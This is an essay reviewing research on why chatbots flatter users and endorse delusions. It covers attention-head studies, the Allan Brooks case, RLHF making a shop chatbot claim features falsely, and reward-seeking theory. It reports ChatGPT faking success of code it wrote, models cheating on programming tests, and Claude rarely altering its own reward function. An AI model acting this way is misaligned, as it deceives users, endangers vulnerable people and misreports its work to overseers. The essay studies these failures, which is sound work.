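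These experiments changed the instructions but not the reward. They suggest a problem that could arise with a reward that measured only sycophancy, since it would score the accuracy prompt's cold replies as an improvement. In theory, Shapira and colleagues' penalty would limit this damage because it keeps whatever preference the original reward had for kind corrections over cold ones. Pulipaka and colleagues warn developers not to train on their grader's scores, because a model would learn to satisfy the grader's interpretation of the rules.

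Another possible overcorrection is resisting users who are right. In *FIGS*, no model in any run refused to change its position when a user supplied good evidence, even with the accuracy prompt. But in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's tests, Claude Opus 5 ignored most suggestions even when they came from a reliable source. A chatbot that has learned to resist suggestions in general could fail a user who correctly reports that a doctor has changed their dose.

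### What a successful fix proves

If sycophancy falls after developers change the reward, that shows the reward can control it, but not that an earlier reward created it, because training can remove habits that came from elsewhere. For example, only one of the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues measured was already present in every base model. A penalty could reduce both, so its success wouldn't reveal this difference.

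A fix may also work by teaching the model to recognise bad claims. Anthropic's graders presumably marked down answers that took one side of a quarrel, and a model trained on thousands of such grades could learn to detect when it has only one side's account. Anthropic's examples suggest something like this. When a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pushback. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Opus 4.7 was steadier and also made better use of what the user had written. If it was steadier because it used that information better, the fix would support the missing-competence explanation.

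The *FIGS* results make it unlikely that a lack of competence is the whole problem. The accuracy prompt gave the models no information about the user's situation, yet it removed most of GPT-6 Astra's and Gemini's sycophancy, so these models must already have been able to avoid most of these errors. Yao and colleagues also found that when an objection named a different answer, most post-trained models gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of, so greater confidence in the right answer would not have prevented this. However, both findings come from everyday disputes and quiz questions, where mistakes are easier to recognise than the early signs of psychosis.

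To separate the two effects, developers could measure how well a model recognises harmful beliefs before and after they change the reward. If endorsement fell while recognition stayed the same, the new reward would have changed how the model uses what it knows. If recognition also improved, developers would need to compare the model with one that had learned to recognise such beliefs but was still trained with the old reward.

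## Does the model know better?

If a model recognises that a belief is false and endorses it anyway, a lack of competence can't explain the endorsement. To find such cases, researchers have to measure what a model recognises separately from what it says to the user. They have compared its answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, and examined its internal activity while it agrees. Here, "knows" means only that the model holds the information and can use it in some setting.

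### Right answers that disappear

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants, including Claude 2 and GPT-4, all now long outdated. They chose 15 famous poems and checked that each assistant could name the poet. Then they wrote 300 requests for analysis in which the user credited one of the poems to someone else. The assistants frequently repeated the mistake without mentioning the real author. One assistant that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" attributed it to Sylvia Plath when the user did.

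The assistants also sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones when challenged, even after stating high confidence in them. When the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being "really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%.

These results show that the assistants had the right information, but not that they used it when they replied. An assistant asked to analyse a poem might repeat the wrong poet's name because nothing prompted it to check, as people do when they read a wrong label under a painting they know. It is harder to explain this way why assistants abandoned correct answers they had just given. But a user's objection is some evidence of a mistake, though weak, and a model that gives it too much weight may have poor judgement rather than a habit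 of pleasing.

### Allan Brooks and the second chatbot

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks he talked with it for 300 hours and came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated *New York Times* investigation, draws on his full chat history. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

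The reporters then gave excerpts from the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked for the next reply. Both continued much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a striking example of models whose knowledge of right and wrong has little influence on what they do.

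The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two requests differed in more than the user's wish for approval. Brooks's message to Gemini laid out the whole fantasy at once, whereas his conversation with ChatGPT had built it up from an ordinary remark about physics. A summary may be easier to judge. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told the reporters that in long conversations chatbots can have trouble recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory. It is also unclear whether Brooks used the same version of Gemini that the reporters tested. A fairer test would present the same excerpts as a stranger's conversation, but the reporters don't describe one.

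One episode in the transcript is harder to explain by gradual drift. ChatGPT wrote real programs to help Brooks break encryption, and when they made little progress, it faked success. A lack of ability explains why the programs failed, but not why ChatGPT reported that they had worked. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas and programs for the reporters, said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat". The transcript can't show whether anything in the model represented the success as fake.

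### Heads that register an error

Researchers can look for such a signal directly in models whose internal numbers are public. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains small components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. The heads add their results to a running set of numbers that later layers use. Researchers can record what each head contributes, or switch it off and see what changes.

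Pandey (2026) used these methods in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* to compare two explanations for why a model agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In the first, the model has learned to please the user and doesn't distinguish true beliefs from false ones. In the second, the model detects the error, but later processing still produces agreement.

Pandey tested twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey gave each model pairs of trivia prompts in which the user stated either a right or a wrong opinion, and measured how much each attention head's contribution differed between the two. Pandey then repeated the measurement with true and false statements on other subjects, with no user opinion to agree with. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, 13 of the 15 heads that responded most strongly were the same in both tests, compared with about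 one expected by chance. The median overlap across the twelve models was 67%.

Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. Agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements barely moved, from 69% to 70%. The heads apparently help the model resist a false claim, and it can lose that resistance without losing its factual knowledge. (In Qwen3-8B, accuracy stayed at 50% when the heads were silent, but that is what guessing would give on a balanced true-or-false test.)

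Pandey concludes that these models detect the user's error and agree anyway, but the silencing experiment doesn't quite establish this. Gemma rejected most of the false beliefs to begin with, and the measurements average over the prompts where it rejected them and those where it agreed. The error signal could have been strong when Gemma rejected the belief and weak when it agreed, in which case Gemma would sometimes have agreed because it failed to detect the error.

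Changes in training provide stronger evidence. Meta built Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B from the same base model but updated the post-training for 3.3. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, yet the overlap between the two sets of 72 top heads only fell from 57 to 51. When Pandey removed the sycophancy signal from the models' internal activity, agreement rose by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. We would expect this if the new training had taught the model to make better use of a signal it already had.

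Pandey also trained two small models to be less sycophantic, using DPO on 1,000 pairs of trivia answers. Agreement with false beliefs fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Gemma's higher starting rate shows how much such figures depend on the test. A classifier trained to detect sycophancy from the models' internal activity still detected false statements about as well as before. The training therefore seems to have changed the models' behaviour without changing their ability to recognise false statements.

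The result doesn't extend to matters of opinion. When the user expressed a view on a contested question, many of the same heads were active, but their signal was unrelated to the one for factual errors, and silencing them had small and inconsistent effects. Many harmful endorsements concern a quarrel or a plan, where there may be no factual error to detect.

### How the user's opinion reaches the answer

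*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced how a user's opinion affects a model internally. It tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, though that figure includes questions they couldn't have answered anyway. Two of the models, OPT and Pythia, are base models that had no training on approval, yet all seven agreed with the user at least 46.6% of the time.

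Wang and colleagues also checked which answer a model would have given if it had stopped at each layer. With no user opinion in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B developed a clear preference for the correct answer in its later layers. With a wrong opinion in the prompt, it began to favor the user's answer at around layer 19 and never developed a strong preference for the correct one. Despite the paper's title, the opinion seems to have prevented the model from settling on the truth more than it overrode it.

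Agreement changed by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model when the user claimed to be a professor rather than a beginner. If the models treated the user's opinion as evidence, a professor's opinion should have had more influence. But Yao and colleagues found that professors did have more influence, so the result may depend on the models or the wording.

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used only questions that a model answered correctly alone but got wrong once the user stated a wrong opinion, which rules out simple ignorance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to influence the answer at around layer 12, before the model retrieved an answer at layer 17. A small group of early attention heads carried the opinion, even when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest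 and most abundant element". The later heads that normally retrieve the correct answer then retrieved the user's. Disabling the early heads removed most of the agreement and left accuracy almost unchanged.

Silencing heads reduced sycophancy in this experiment but increased it in Pandey's. Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads Pandey silenced track truth, because Pandey found them by comparing right opinions with wrong ones, while the heads in their own experiment carry whatever the user believes. If that is correct, some heads in a model bring the user's view into the answer and others help counteract it.

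"Are you sure?" doesn't name an answer for the model to adopt, so it engaged a different group of heads. Several of these strongly encoded the correct answer, apparently to suppress it. The claim that a model knows better fits this case best. When the user names an answer, the model still holds the correct one, but the user's opinion may redirect it before it retrieves that answer.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of objection in two smaller models. The attention heads that mattered most attended unusually strongly to the user's words of doubt. Adjusting these heads' activity made the models abandon fewer correct answers, with little effect on the accuracy of their first answers.

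| Experiment | Gave in to the user, before → after (%) | Accuracy without pressure, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pandey, Gemma-2-2B, error heads silenced | 28 → 81 | 69 → 70 |
| Genadi and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, heads adjusted | 51.7 → 25.0 | 51.8 → 51.2 |
| Genadi and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B, heads adjusted | 40.7 → 34.4 | 52.4 → 54.8 |

Genadi and colleagues found only limited overlap between the signal they adjusted and the truthfulness signals others had identified, and concluded that accuracy and resistance to pressure are related but distinct. Pandey responds that the same heads can carry different signals for different tasks. On either interpretation, these models could become much more or less agreeable without learning or forgetting any facts. That is strong evidence against a lack of competence as the main explanation for sycophancy on quiz questions. It doesn't show that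 rewards for approval created the tendency, and Pandey found some of the same overlap between heads in a base model.

### From trivia to delusions and suicide risk

A model's training data includes many texts that name the capital of Australia, but none that establish whether a particular user has been given a mission. To recognise a delusion, the model has to draw conclusions about the user from what they write, often over many messages. The experiments on attention heads did not test this, so a model that detects a wrong capital might still miss a delusion.

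*The Assistant Axis* (2026) comes closer. It describes a conversation in which a user of Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, became convinced they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. The researchers tracked how far the model's internal activity moved from its default assistant persona. Qwen hedged at first, but drifted as the user pushed back and went on to support the delusion uncritically. When the researchers limited the drift and reran the conversation, Qwen hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Limiting the drift didn't teach the model anything about delusions, so it must already have been able to respond better. This is only one conversation, though, and role continuation explains the drift at least as well as agreeableness does.

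Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested the competence explanation on real messages about suicide and self-harm, including 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit support forum. They gave each post to eight models, sometimes with labels for themes a classifier had found in it, such as self-hate or feeling like a burden. If the models respond badly because they don't recognise what they are reading, the labels should help. On the Reddit posts, the labels didn't significantly reduce any model's share of risky replies, and they increased it for four models. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 39.4% to 56.7%.

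A response protocol written with clinicians worked far better. It gave instructions for acknowledging the disclosure, checking on the person's immediate safety and guiding them towards support. It significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. With both the protocol and the labels, no model gave risky replies to more than 3.3% of the Reddit posts. An AI judge graded the replies, so these percentages don't show whether the people who wrote the posts would have felt helped.

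The experiment can't show whether the models didn't know what a clinician would do, or they knew but didn't do it without instructions. Either way, telling them what the post was about wasn't enough. Trained agreeableness doesn't explain much of this failure, because Goel and colleagues attribute the risk in the models' ordinary replies mainly to inattention and refusal to engage.

### Signs that models miss

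People on r/SuicideWatch usually say fairly directly what is wrong, but others don't. A user who mentions giving away their dog and then asks for help with a will may be preparing to move abroad or planning to die. A chatbot that just drafts the will has either failed to detect a possible warning sign or detected it and not mentioned it, but it hasn't endorsed any belief.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that a model's first reply acknowledged the risk 85% of the time when the user disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, but 27% of the time when the user disclosed past suicidal thoughts. A habit of pleasing doesn't obviously explain this gap, since there is little reason to think people with a history of suicidal thoughts want less acknowledgement. Poor recognition of risk is a more plausible explanation,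 and acknowledgement did become more likely as the user disclosed more risks.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) attributes some failures to each cause. It reports that models such as GPT-4o responded inappropriately to several serious conditions and that they encouraged delusional thinking, "likely due to their sycophancy". Larger and newer models did so as well. Like Perez and colleagues' early results, this casts doubt on the idea that models only need to become more capable.

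Warning signs that emerge slowly are probably the hardest to recognise. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, to 15 models in late 2025. The simulated user began with stress and a reasonable question about online tracking, and gradually became psychotic. Four raters judged when each model first described the user's state in clinical terms. The researchers also counted the days on which each model advised the user to talk to it less or stop.

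| Model | First day of clinical framing | Days on which it advised limiting or stopping chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | 0 |

The competence explanation fits this evidence fairly well. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it was changing ChatGPT to "better detect signs of mental or emotional distress", and GPT-5.1 did respond to the signs one to two weeks earlier than GPT-4o. The change from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was larger. However, early recognition isn't always good. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the user as a patient on day 3, after he wrote that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature.

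The raters could judge only what the models wrote, so a model that detected the problem and went along with the user would look the same as one that detected nothing. Four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never used clinical language or told the user that he might be unwell. But they explained less and gave more emotional support as he deteriorated, so something in the messages evidently affected them.

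GPT-5.1 shows that a model can recognise a user's delusion without protecting him from it. By the fourth week, both versions consistently described the problem in clinical terms, but neither ever suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot, which had become part of his delusion. Instead, they presented themselves as helpers. Rewarding a model for keeping users happy, or for bringing them back, could produce this behaviour, but so could training it on the reasonable principle that one doesn't abandon a person in distress.

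### Unsure models give in more easily

A model's lack of competence and its trained agreeableness can also make each other worse. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, models gave in more often when they were uncertain, but the effect was much larger in some models than in others. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the user's wrong answer 7.0% of the time when it had been certain and 77.2% of the time when it hadn't. On some subjects, uncertainty hardly changed how often OLMo 3.1 32B switched.

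Llama 3.3 was sycophantic on only 3.5% of Pandey's trivia prompts. The trivia and economics tests are too different to compare directly, and the percentages imply that Llama was uncertain about only around 4% of the economics questions. Still, the results suggest that a model can show almost no sycophancy on questions it finds easy and remain very suggestible on the rest. The p(1 − p) factor in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's theory implies that training also changes a model more when it is unsure.

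*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports something similar for claims that are hard to check. The eight models it tested almost always kept to well-established facts, whichever pressure tactic the user tried. On logic puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. A belief in a secret mission is extremely hard to refute, because the believer can explain away any missing evidence. If the pattern extends to such beliefs, a modest tendency to agree that does little harm on quiz questions could do much more in a conversation about a delusion. In that case, improving the model's knowledge and improving its training reward would each help.

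### Whose competence failed?

The problem may be the raters' competence rather than the model's. Some of Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers fell for misconceptions. A model trained on such raters' choices could be capable of answering correctly and still learn to give the answer they would approve of. The raters' ignorance would then have created an incentive conflict between accuracy and approval.

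Ordinary raters would probably find delusions even harder to judge than misconceptions. After reading hundreds of pages of Brooks's conversation, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". But the therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks's best friend of 20 years was also drawn into the fantasy. A rater who sees one enthusiastic reply about a new kind of mathematics has far less information than any of them had.

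Developers decide what raters see and what the safety tests measure. Sterna and colleagues note that developers often train and test safeguards on isolated messages, in which the model responds to a single crisis and someone grades its reply. Such a test can't detect harm that builds up over 30 days of messages, or safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows. A model that passes may never have been trained to recognize harm that develops slowly. When Brooks reported what had happened to him, an OpenAI support agent eventually wrote that it showed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

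Goel and colleagues' protocol suggests that clinicians can make up for some of what raters and developers lack. Goel and colleagues gave it to the model as an instruction, which leaves the model's training unchanged. Developers could also include clinicians' judgements in the reward, but these would still have to outweigh the reward for pleasing the user.

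## Is a habit of pleasing different from a lack of care?

When a chatbot recognises a delusion and endorses it anyway, it may have a trained habit of pleasing people, or the user's good may have no influence on what it writes. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the second description, and head one passage of *AI-Induced Psychosis* "The AI Knows Better — It Just Doesn't Care". But both descriptions may be true, since a habit of pleasing people even when it harms them could be what a lack of care looks like.

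### John and his friends

Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison of a man named John, who agrees that worsening psychosis is bad and that flattery worsens it, but flatters his vulnerable friends anyway.

This is a good reason not to give John power, but it doesn't fully explain his behaviour. His two opinions are general, and he could hold both without realising that these friends are close to psychosis. If he thinks they are just excited about a new hobby, he is mistaken about them but may still care about them a good deal. A chatbot can likewise condemn flattery in general and fail to detect psychosis in a particular user. The evidence that models detect errors while agreeing with them comes mostly from quiz questions, so it doesn't settle whether chatbots detect psychosis in the users they agree with.

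Even if John recognises his friends' condition, "he doesn't care" doesn't explain why he flatters them, because a man who cared nothing for his friends could just as easily ignore them. Yudkowsky and Soares see local behaviour in chatbots that pushes people towards psychosis, with no strategy behind it. They don't claim that chatbots want to cause psychosis, and they point out that when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it doesn't persuade him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more.

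Their deeper explanation is that "you don't get what you train for". Developers aim at one goal, but training instils brittle proxies, substitutes that match the goal in familiar cases but not in others. A habit of pleasing people would be a good example of such a proxy, so their view is closer to the incentive conflict explanation than their heading suggests.

If raters reward agreement and the model learns to agree, the developers got what they trained for and should train for something else. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies are capable of training that would reach the root of the problem. Blank and colleagues' experiments give them some support, because developers in those experiments rewarded better writing and got more sycophancy. Models improved after OpenAI and Anthropic changed their training, which is some evidence for the first view, though neither company isolated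 the effect of the new reward.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared how psychopaths, other offenders and healthy people judged moral dilemmas, and found the same pattern in all three groups. *Rational, emotional, or both* cites research linking psychopathy to what people choose to do in such dilemmas but not to what they judge to be right. Other evidence suggests that psychopaths' moral judgment is worse than this, and that they often appeal to "the rules" without identifying what makes an act wrong. Reciting rules is even weaker evidence of moral understanding in a chatbot, because its training text repeats the rules about psychosis many times and it can recite them whatever else it has learned.

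### Indifference with a direction

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RLHF makes models indifferent to truth in this sense. If a model were merely indifferent, its errors should have no particular direction. An experiment with a simulated shop examined models' errors when the reward was customer satisfaction.

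In the shop, a chatbot helped customers who wanted a certain feature, such as 5G. The researchers told the chatbot that the cheapest item had the feature, told it that the item lacked the feature, or gave it no information either way. They compared two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with versions trained by RLHF to maximise customers' immediate satisfaction. The table gives the results for Llama 3. In the remaining replies, the chatbot said it was uncertain.

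| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature was there, before → after RLHF (%) | Claimed it was missing, before → after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5 → 97.8 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Nothing either way | 20.9 → 84.5 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8 → 67.9 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the models believed, by asking them multiple-choice questions and reading off the probability they gave to each answer. They conclude that RLHF had not so much confused the model about the truth as left it "uncommitted to reporting it". To measure this, they propose a Bullshit Index,

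BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether it then claims that the statement is true. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs perfectly, or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

The index can give the same score for indifference to the truth to a model that answers yes too often, as a flatterer would, and to one that answers no too often. Suppose a model assigns five products a 90% chance of having the feature and another five a 10% chance. If it answers yes for the first five and no for the others, its index is 0. If it answers yes for the first five and also for four of the others, its index is about 0.67. The index is also about 0.67 if it answers no for all the unlikely products and for four of the likely ones.

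The table shows that after RLHF, the chatbot gave false good news far more often and false bad news less often. It wrongly denied a feature in 1.2% of replies, down from 3.7%. A reward for satisfying customers can produce this pattern, but indifference to truth can't by itself. The chatbot also hadn't become completely indifferent, because it still claimed the feature more often when the item had it than when it didn't.

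After RLHF, customers gave the top rating to more than 80% of replies, a 48% increase. But the model more often misled customers with literally true statements, which Liang and colleagues call paltering, and the estimated damage each such reply did to the customer's purchase nearly doubled. A salesperson who mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its risks is paltering. The models were small and are now old, and the researchers had trained them purely for immediate satisfaction, so commercial training probably has a weaker effect. Still, the results are hard to explain without the incentive to please customers.

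Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this. They could say that a model that gave proper weight to the truth would not have followed the reward so far. On that view, training explains why the model tends to please users, and a lack of care explains why nothing stopped that tendency. This view is reasonable, but it makes the reward an essential part of the explanation.

Liang and colleagues measured indifference to truth, which is different from indifference to the person. For example, a friend who praises a terrible haircut may still care very much about the person who has it.

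### Feeling concern and acting on it

Care can mean feeling concern for someone, or it can mean that the person's good consistently influences what one does, even in unfamiliar situations or when doing something else would be more rewarding. People often have both, but a nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for a patient and still check the dose twice.

Sympathy for someone can also make people less useful to them. In an experiment in *Lying Because We Care* (Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis, 2017), 396 students privately rated a badly written essay. Some then read that the writer's cousin had just died, while the others read about the writer's trip to a grocery shop. All the students then rated the essay again, this time for the writer to see, knowing that honest feedback could help the writer improve it and win a small prize. Those who had read about the death raised their ratings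 by an average of 5.4 points out of 100, compared with 2.1 points for the others.

Compassion made the students more anxious to spare the writer's feelings, but it didn't make them place more importance on helping the writer improve. In a further experiment, compassion increased lies that earned money for a charity but not lies that earned money for the liar, so it didn't make people dishonest in general. Emma Levine, who also studies well-meant lies, calls praise of this kind paternalistic if the truth would have let the person do better next time.

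The effect was small, and very little was at stake in the essay. Lupoli told PsyPost that compassion might make people more honest when honesty would do far more good than a lie. Honesty would presumably do far more good for someone who has stopped their medication. So the experiment shows that flattery is poor evidence of a lack of feeling, but not that compassionate people would endorse a delusion.

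Researchers at Anthropic have found something similar inside a chatbot. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with particular emotions. For each of 171 emotion words, they averaged the model's internal activity over the matching stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a direction in the model's activity for each word, which they could strengthen or weaken while the model replied to users.

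Strengthening the direction for "loving" made Claude more sycophantic, while weakening it made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user believed their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Ordinarily, Claude politely questioned the belief, suggested a way to test it, and advised the user to consider talking to someone about the anxiety. With the loving direction strengthened, Claude called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint with hope. With it weakened, Claude rejected the belief more bluntly and did not mention the user's fear.

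Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude feels love, and the direction may partly capture a tender style of writing. But adding more of it made things worse in this test, when it should have helped if chatbots endorsed delusions because they lacked something that works like affection. Taking it away removed both the flattery and the advice to seek help, so the same tendency seems to have contributed to both.

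The researchers also compared Claude before and after post-training, using a message from a user who had stopped talking to most people and now relied on the chatbot. The directions for "loving" and "empathetic" were highly active in both versions. The earlier version began by saying how honoured it was by the user's trust, and only then expressed concern. The later version began by saying that the user might not want to hear its answer, and that it was concerned. If these directions measure warmth, similar warmth can evidently go with different treatment of the user.

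Differences between chatbots also count against explaining endorsement by a lack of feeling. If no current chatbot feels concern, that lack can't explain why Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions so much more often than GPT-5.4 in the replayed conversations. Every chatbot might still endorse fewer delusions if it felt concern. Nobody can test that directly, and the results from the students in Lupoli and colleagues' study and from the altered Claude give little reason to expect it.

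### Yes men and satisfied patients

The second meaning of care is harder to separate from a habit of pleasing. One way to try is to check whether an incentive can make people who know their job and care about those they serve tell others what they want to hear. If it can, this behavior doesn't require a lack of care.

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion whenever the firm relies on the supervisor's judgement to evaluate them. Suppose a worker thinks a project will take ten months, and has heard that the boss expects six. The boss can't check the estimate and judges the worker partly by whether it sounds right, so the worker does better by saying seven than ten.

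The boss in this example may want the truth and dislike flattery. The incentive to agree arises because the boss has nothing better than their own opinion to judge answers by. People who rate chatbots are in the same position when they can't tell whether an answer is correct, so they may reward agreement without enjoying it.

Prendergast's theory doesn't show that people who care also go along with others, however, because the workers in it respond to pay and need not care about the firm. Doctors are a better test, since most of them presumably care about their patients. Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, cite evidence that patients often request tests and treatments of little or no benefit, that doctors often agree, and that patients are more satisfied when they do. Doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were also more likely to order advanced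 scans for recent low back pain, though such scans seldom help.

Fenton and colleagues followed 51,946 American adults. The most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on health care in the following year than the least satisfied quarter, and had a 26% higher risk of dying over an average of 3.9 years. The researchers adjusted for health, income, insurance and earlier spending. When they left out the sickest patients, the difference in mortality grew to 44%.

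This doesn't prove that patients die because their doctors please them, since people who rely heavily on a doctor may be both more satisfied and more ill in ways the survey missed. The evidence about scans is more useful here because it suggests that ratings can influence people we wouldn't ordinarily call uncaring. Fenton and colleagues suggest that weaker incentives to satisfy patients might free doctors to raise unwelcome subjects such as drug use. They also cite studies in which doctors refused a request but kept the patient satisfied by addressing the worry behind it, although these conversations take longer.

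A defender of the missing-care explanation has a good reply. A doctor who orders a useless scan to protect a bonus has put the bonus before the patient, and in that decision the doctor cared too little. A simple inequality shows how this reply works. Suppose that agreeing earns a more units of approval than correcting the person, and does them h more units of harm. Someone who gives each unit of harm c times the weight of a unit of approval will agree when

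a > c × h.

Here c stands for care in the second sense. The inequality describes how a doctor or a model behaves, whether or not either makes the calculation. Suppose the extra approval is 2, and the harm is 1 for praising a weak poem and 50 for endorsing a decision to stop medication. A doctor with c = 1 will praise the poem but won't endorse stopping the medication. A chatbot with c = 0.01 will do both. If the extra approval rises to 60, the doctor will also endorse stopping the medication, even though c hasn't changed.

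One can say that the doctor's incentive was too strong or that the doctor cared too little, but both mean that the incentive outweighed the care. The two descriptions suggest different remedies, since a hospital could make the bonus smaller or hire doctors who care more. A single bad decision can't show whether the problem was the size of the incentive or the lack of care.

A chatbot completely indifferent to harm (c = 0) would endorse a belief for even a tiny gain in approval, however great the harm. One could therefore test for indifference by keeping approval constant, increasing the harm, and seeing whether endorsement falls. Chatbots endorse self-harm far less often than delusions, which suggests that harm has some influence. However, developers have trained chatbots specifically on suicide, and a rule about that one subject could produce the same difference without any general concern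 for the user. A fair test would need harms that developers have not specifically trained chatbots to handle.

Caring people may also hold back a correction for the other person's sake. If an adviser contradicts someone, that person may stop listening, and González-Rodríguez and Seeman advise clinicians not to argue with delusions for a similar reason. This could excuse a chatbot that stays neutral about a user's belief that they have a secret mission, but not one that endorses it.

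Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, answer Prendergast by showing that a firm with the right contract can get its workers both to make an effort and to report truthfully, even if the workers don't become better people. So when a new reward makes a chatbot less sycophantic, we still don't know whether it now gives more weight to the user's good or has learned a different habit that also scores well.

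The comparison with contracts is also imperfect. A worker who is honest because of a contract may stop when the contract ends. A chatbot receives no reward while it talks to users, unless the company is training it on those conversations.

### Shaped by rewards without seeking them

Prendergast's workers want their pay, but Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't assume a chatbot wants anything comparable. He was discussing policy-gradient methods, which include the most common forms of reinforcement learning for chatbots.

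Turner's example is someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the shop is nearby" and "my friends are good company". None of these thoughts needs to be about reward. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The reward changes what the agent tends to do, but the agent need not value it or even know about it.

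He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose the reward without the task over the task without the reward. For a chatbot, this would mean preferring a high score from a displeased user to a low score from a delighted one. Training selects for high scores, but that doesn't show that it produces such an agent, because selecting for a reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. Evolution, for example, selected people for passing on their genes, but most people want food, love and company instead.

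Agreement, warm phrases and real helpfulness all go along with approval in a chatbot's training, so the chatbot could have learned to seek high scores, to write what each user seems to like, or just to produce agreeable sentences. The first looks unlikely because, in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's tests, it made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The third is probably too simple, because models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study agreed inappropriately much less often with users who welcomed disagreement. The second fits both results best, though neither experiment was designed to separate these possibilities.

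The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection to Turner's argument from the pseudonymous writer gwern, who holds that many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms do produce agents that aim at reward. Models that cheat on programming tests to get a better score seem to support gwern's view.

Turner replied in a later essay that such cheating is almost always specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce high-scoring work, rather than pursuit of the score for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude gradually towards altering its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. By this distinction, sycophancy that raters reward is closer to specification gaming than to pursuing the score itself.

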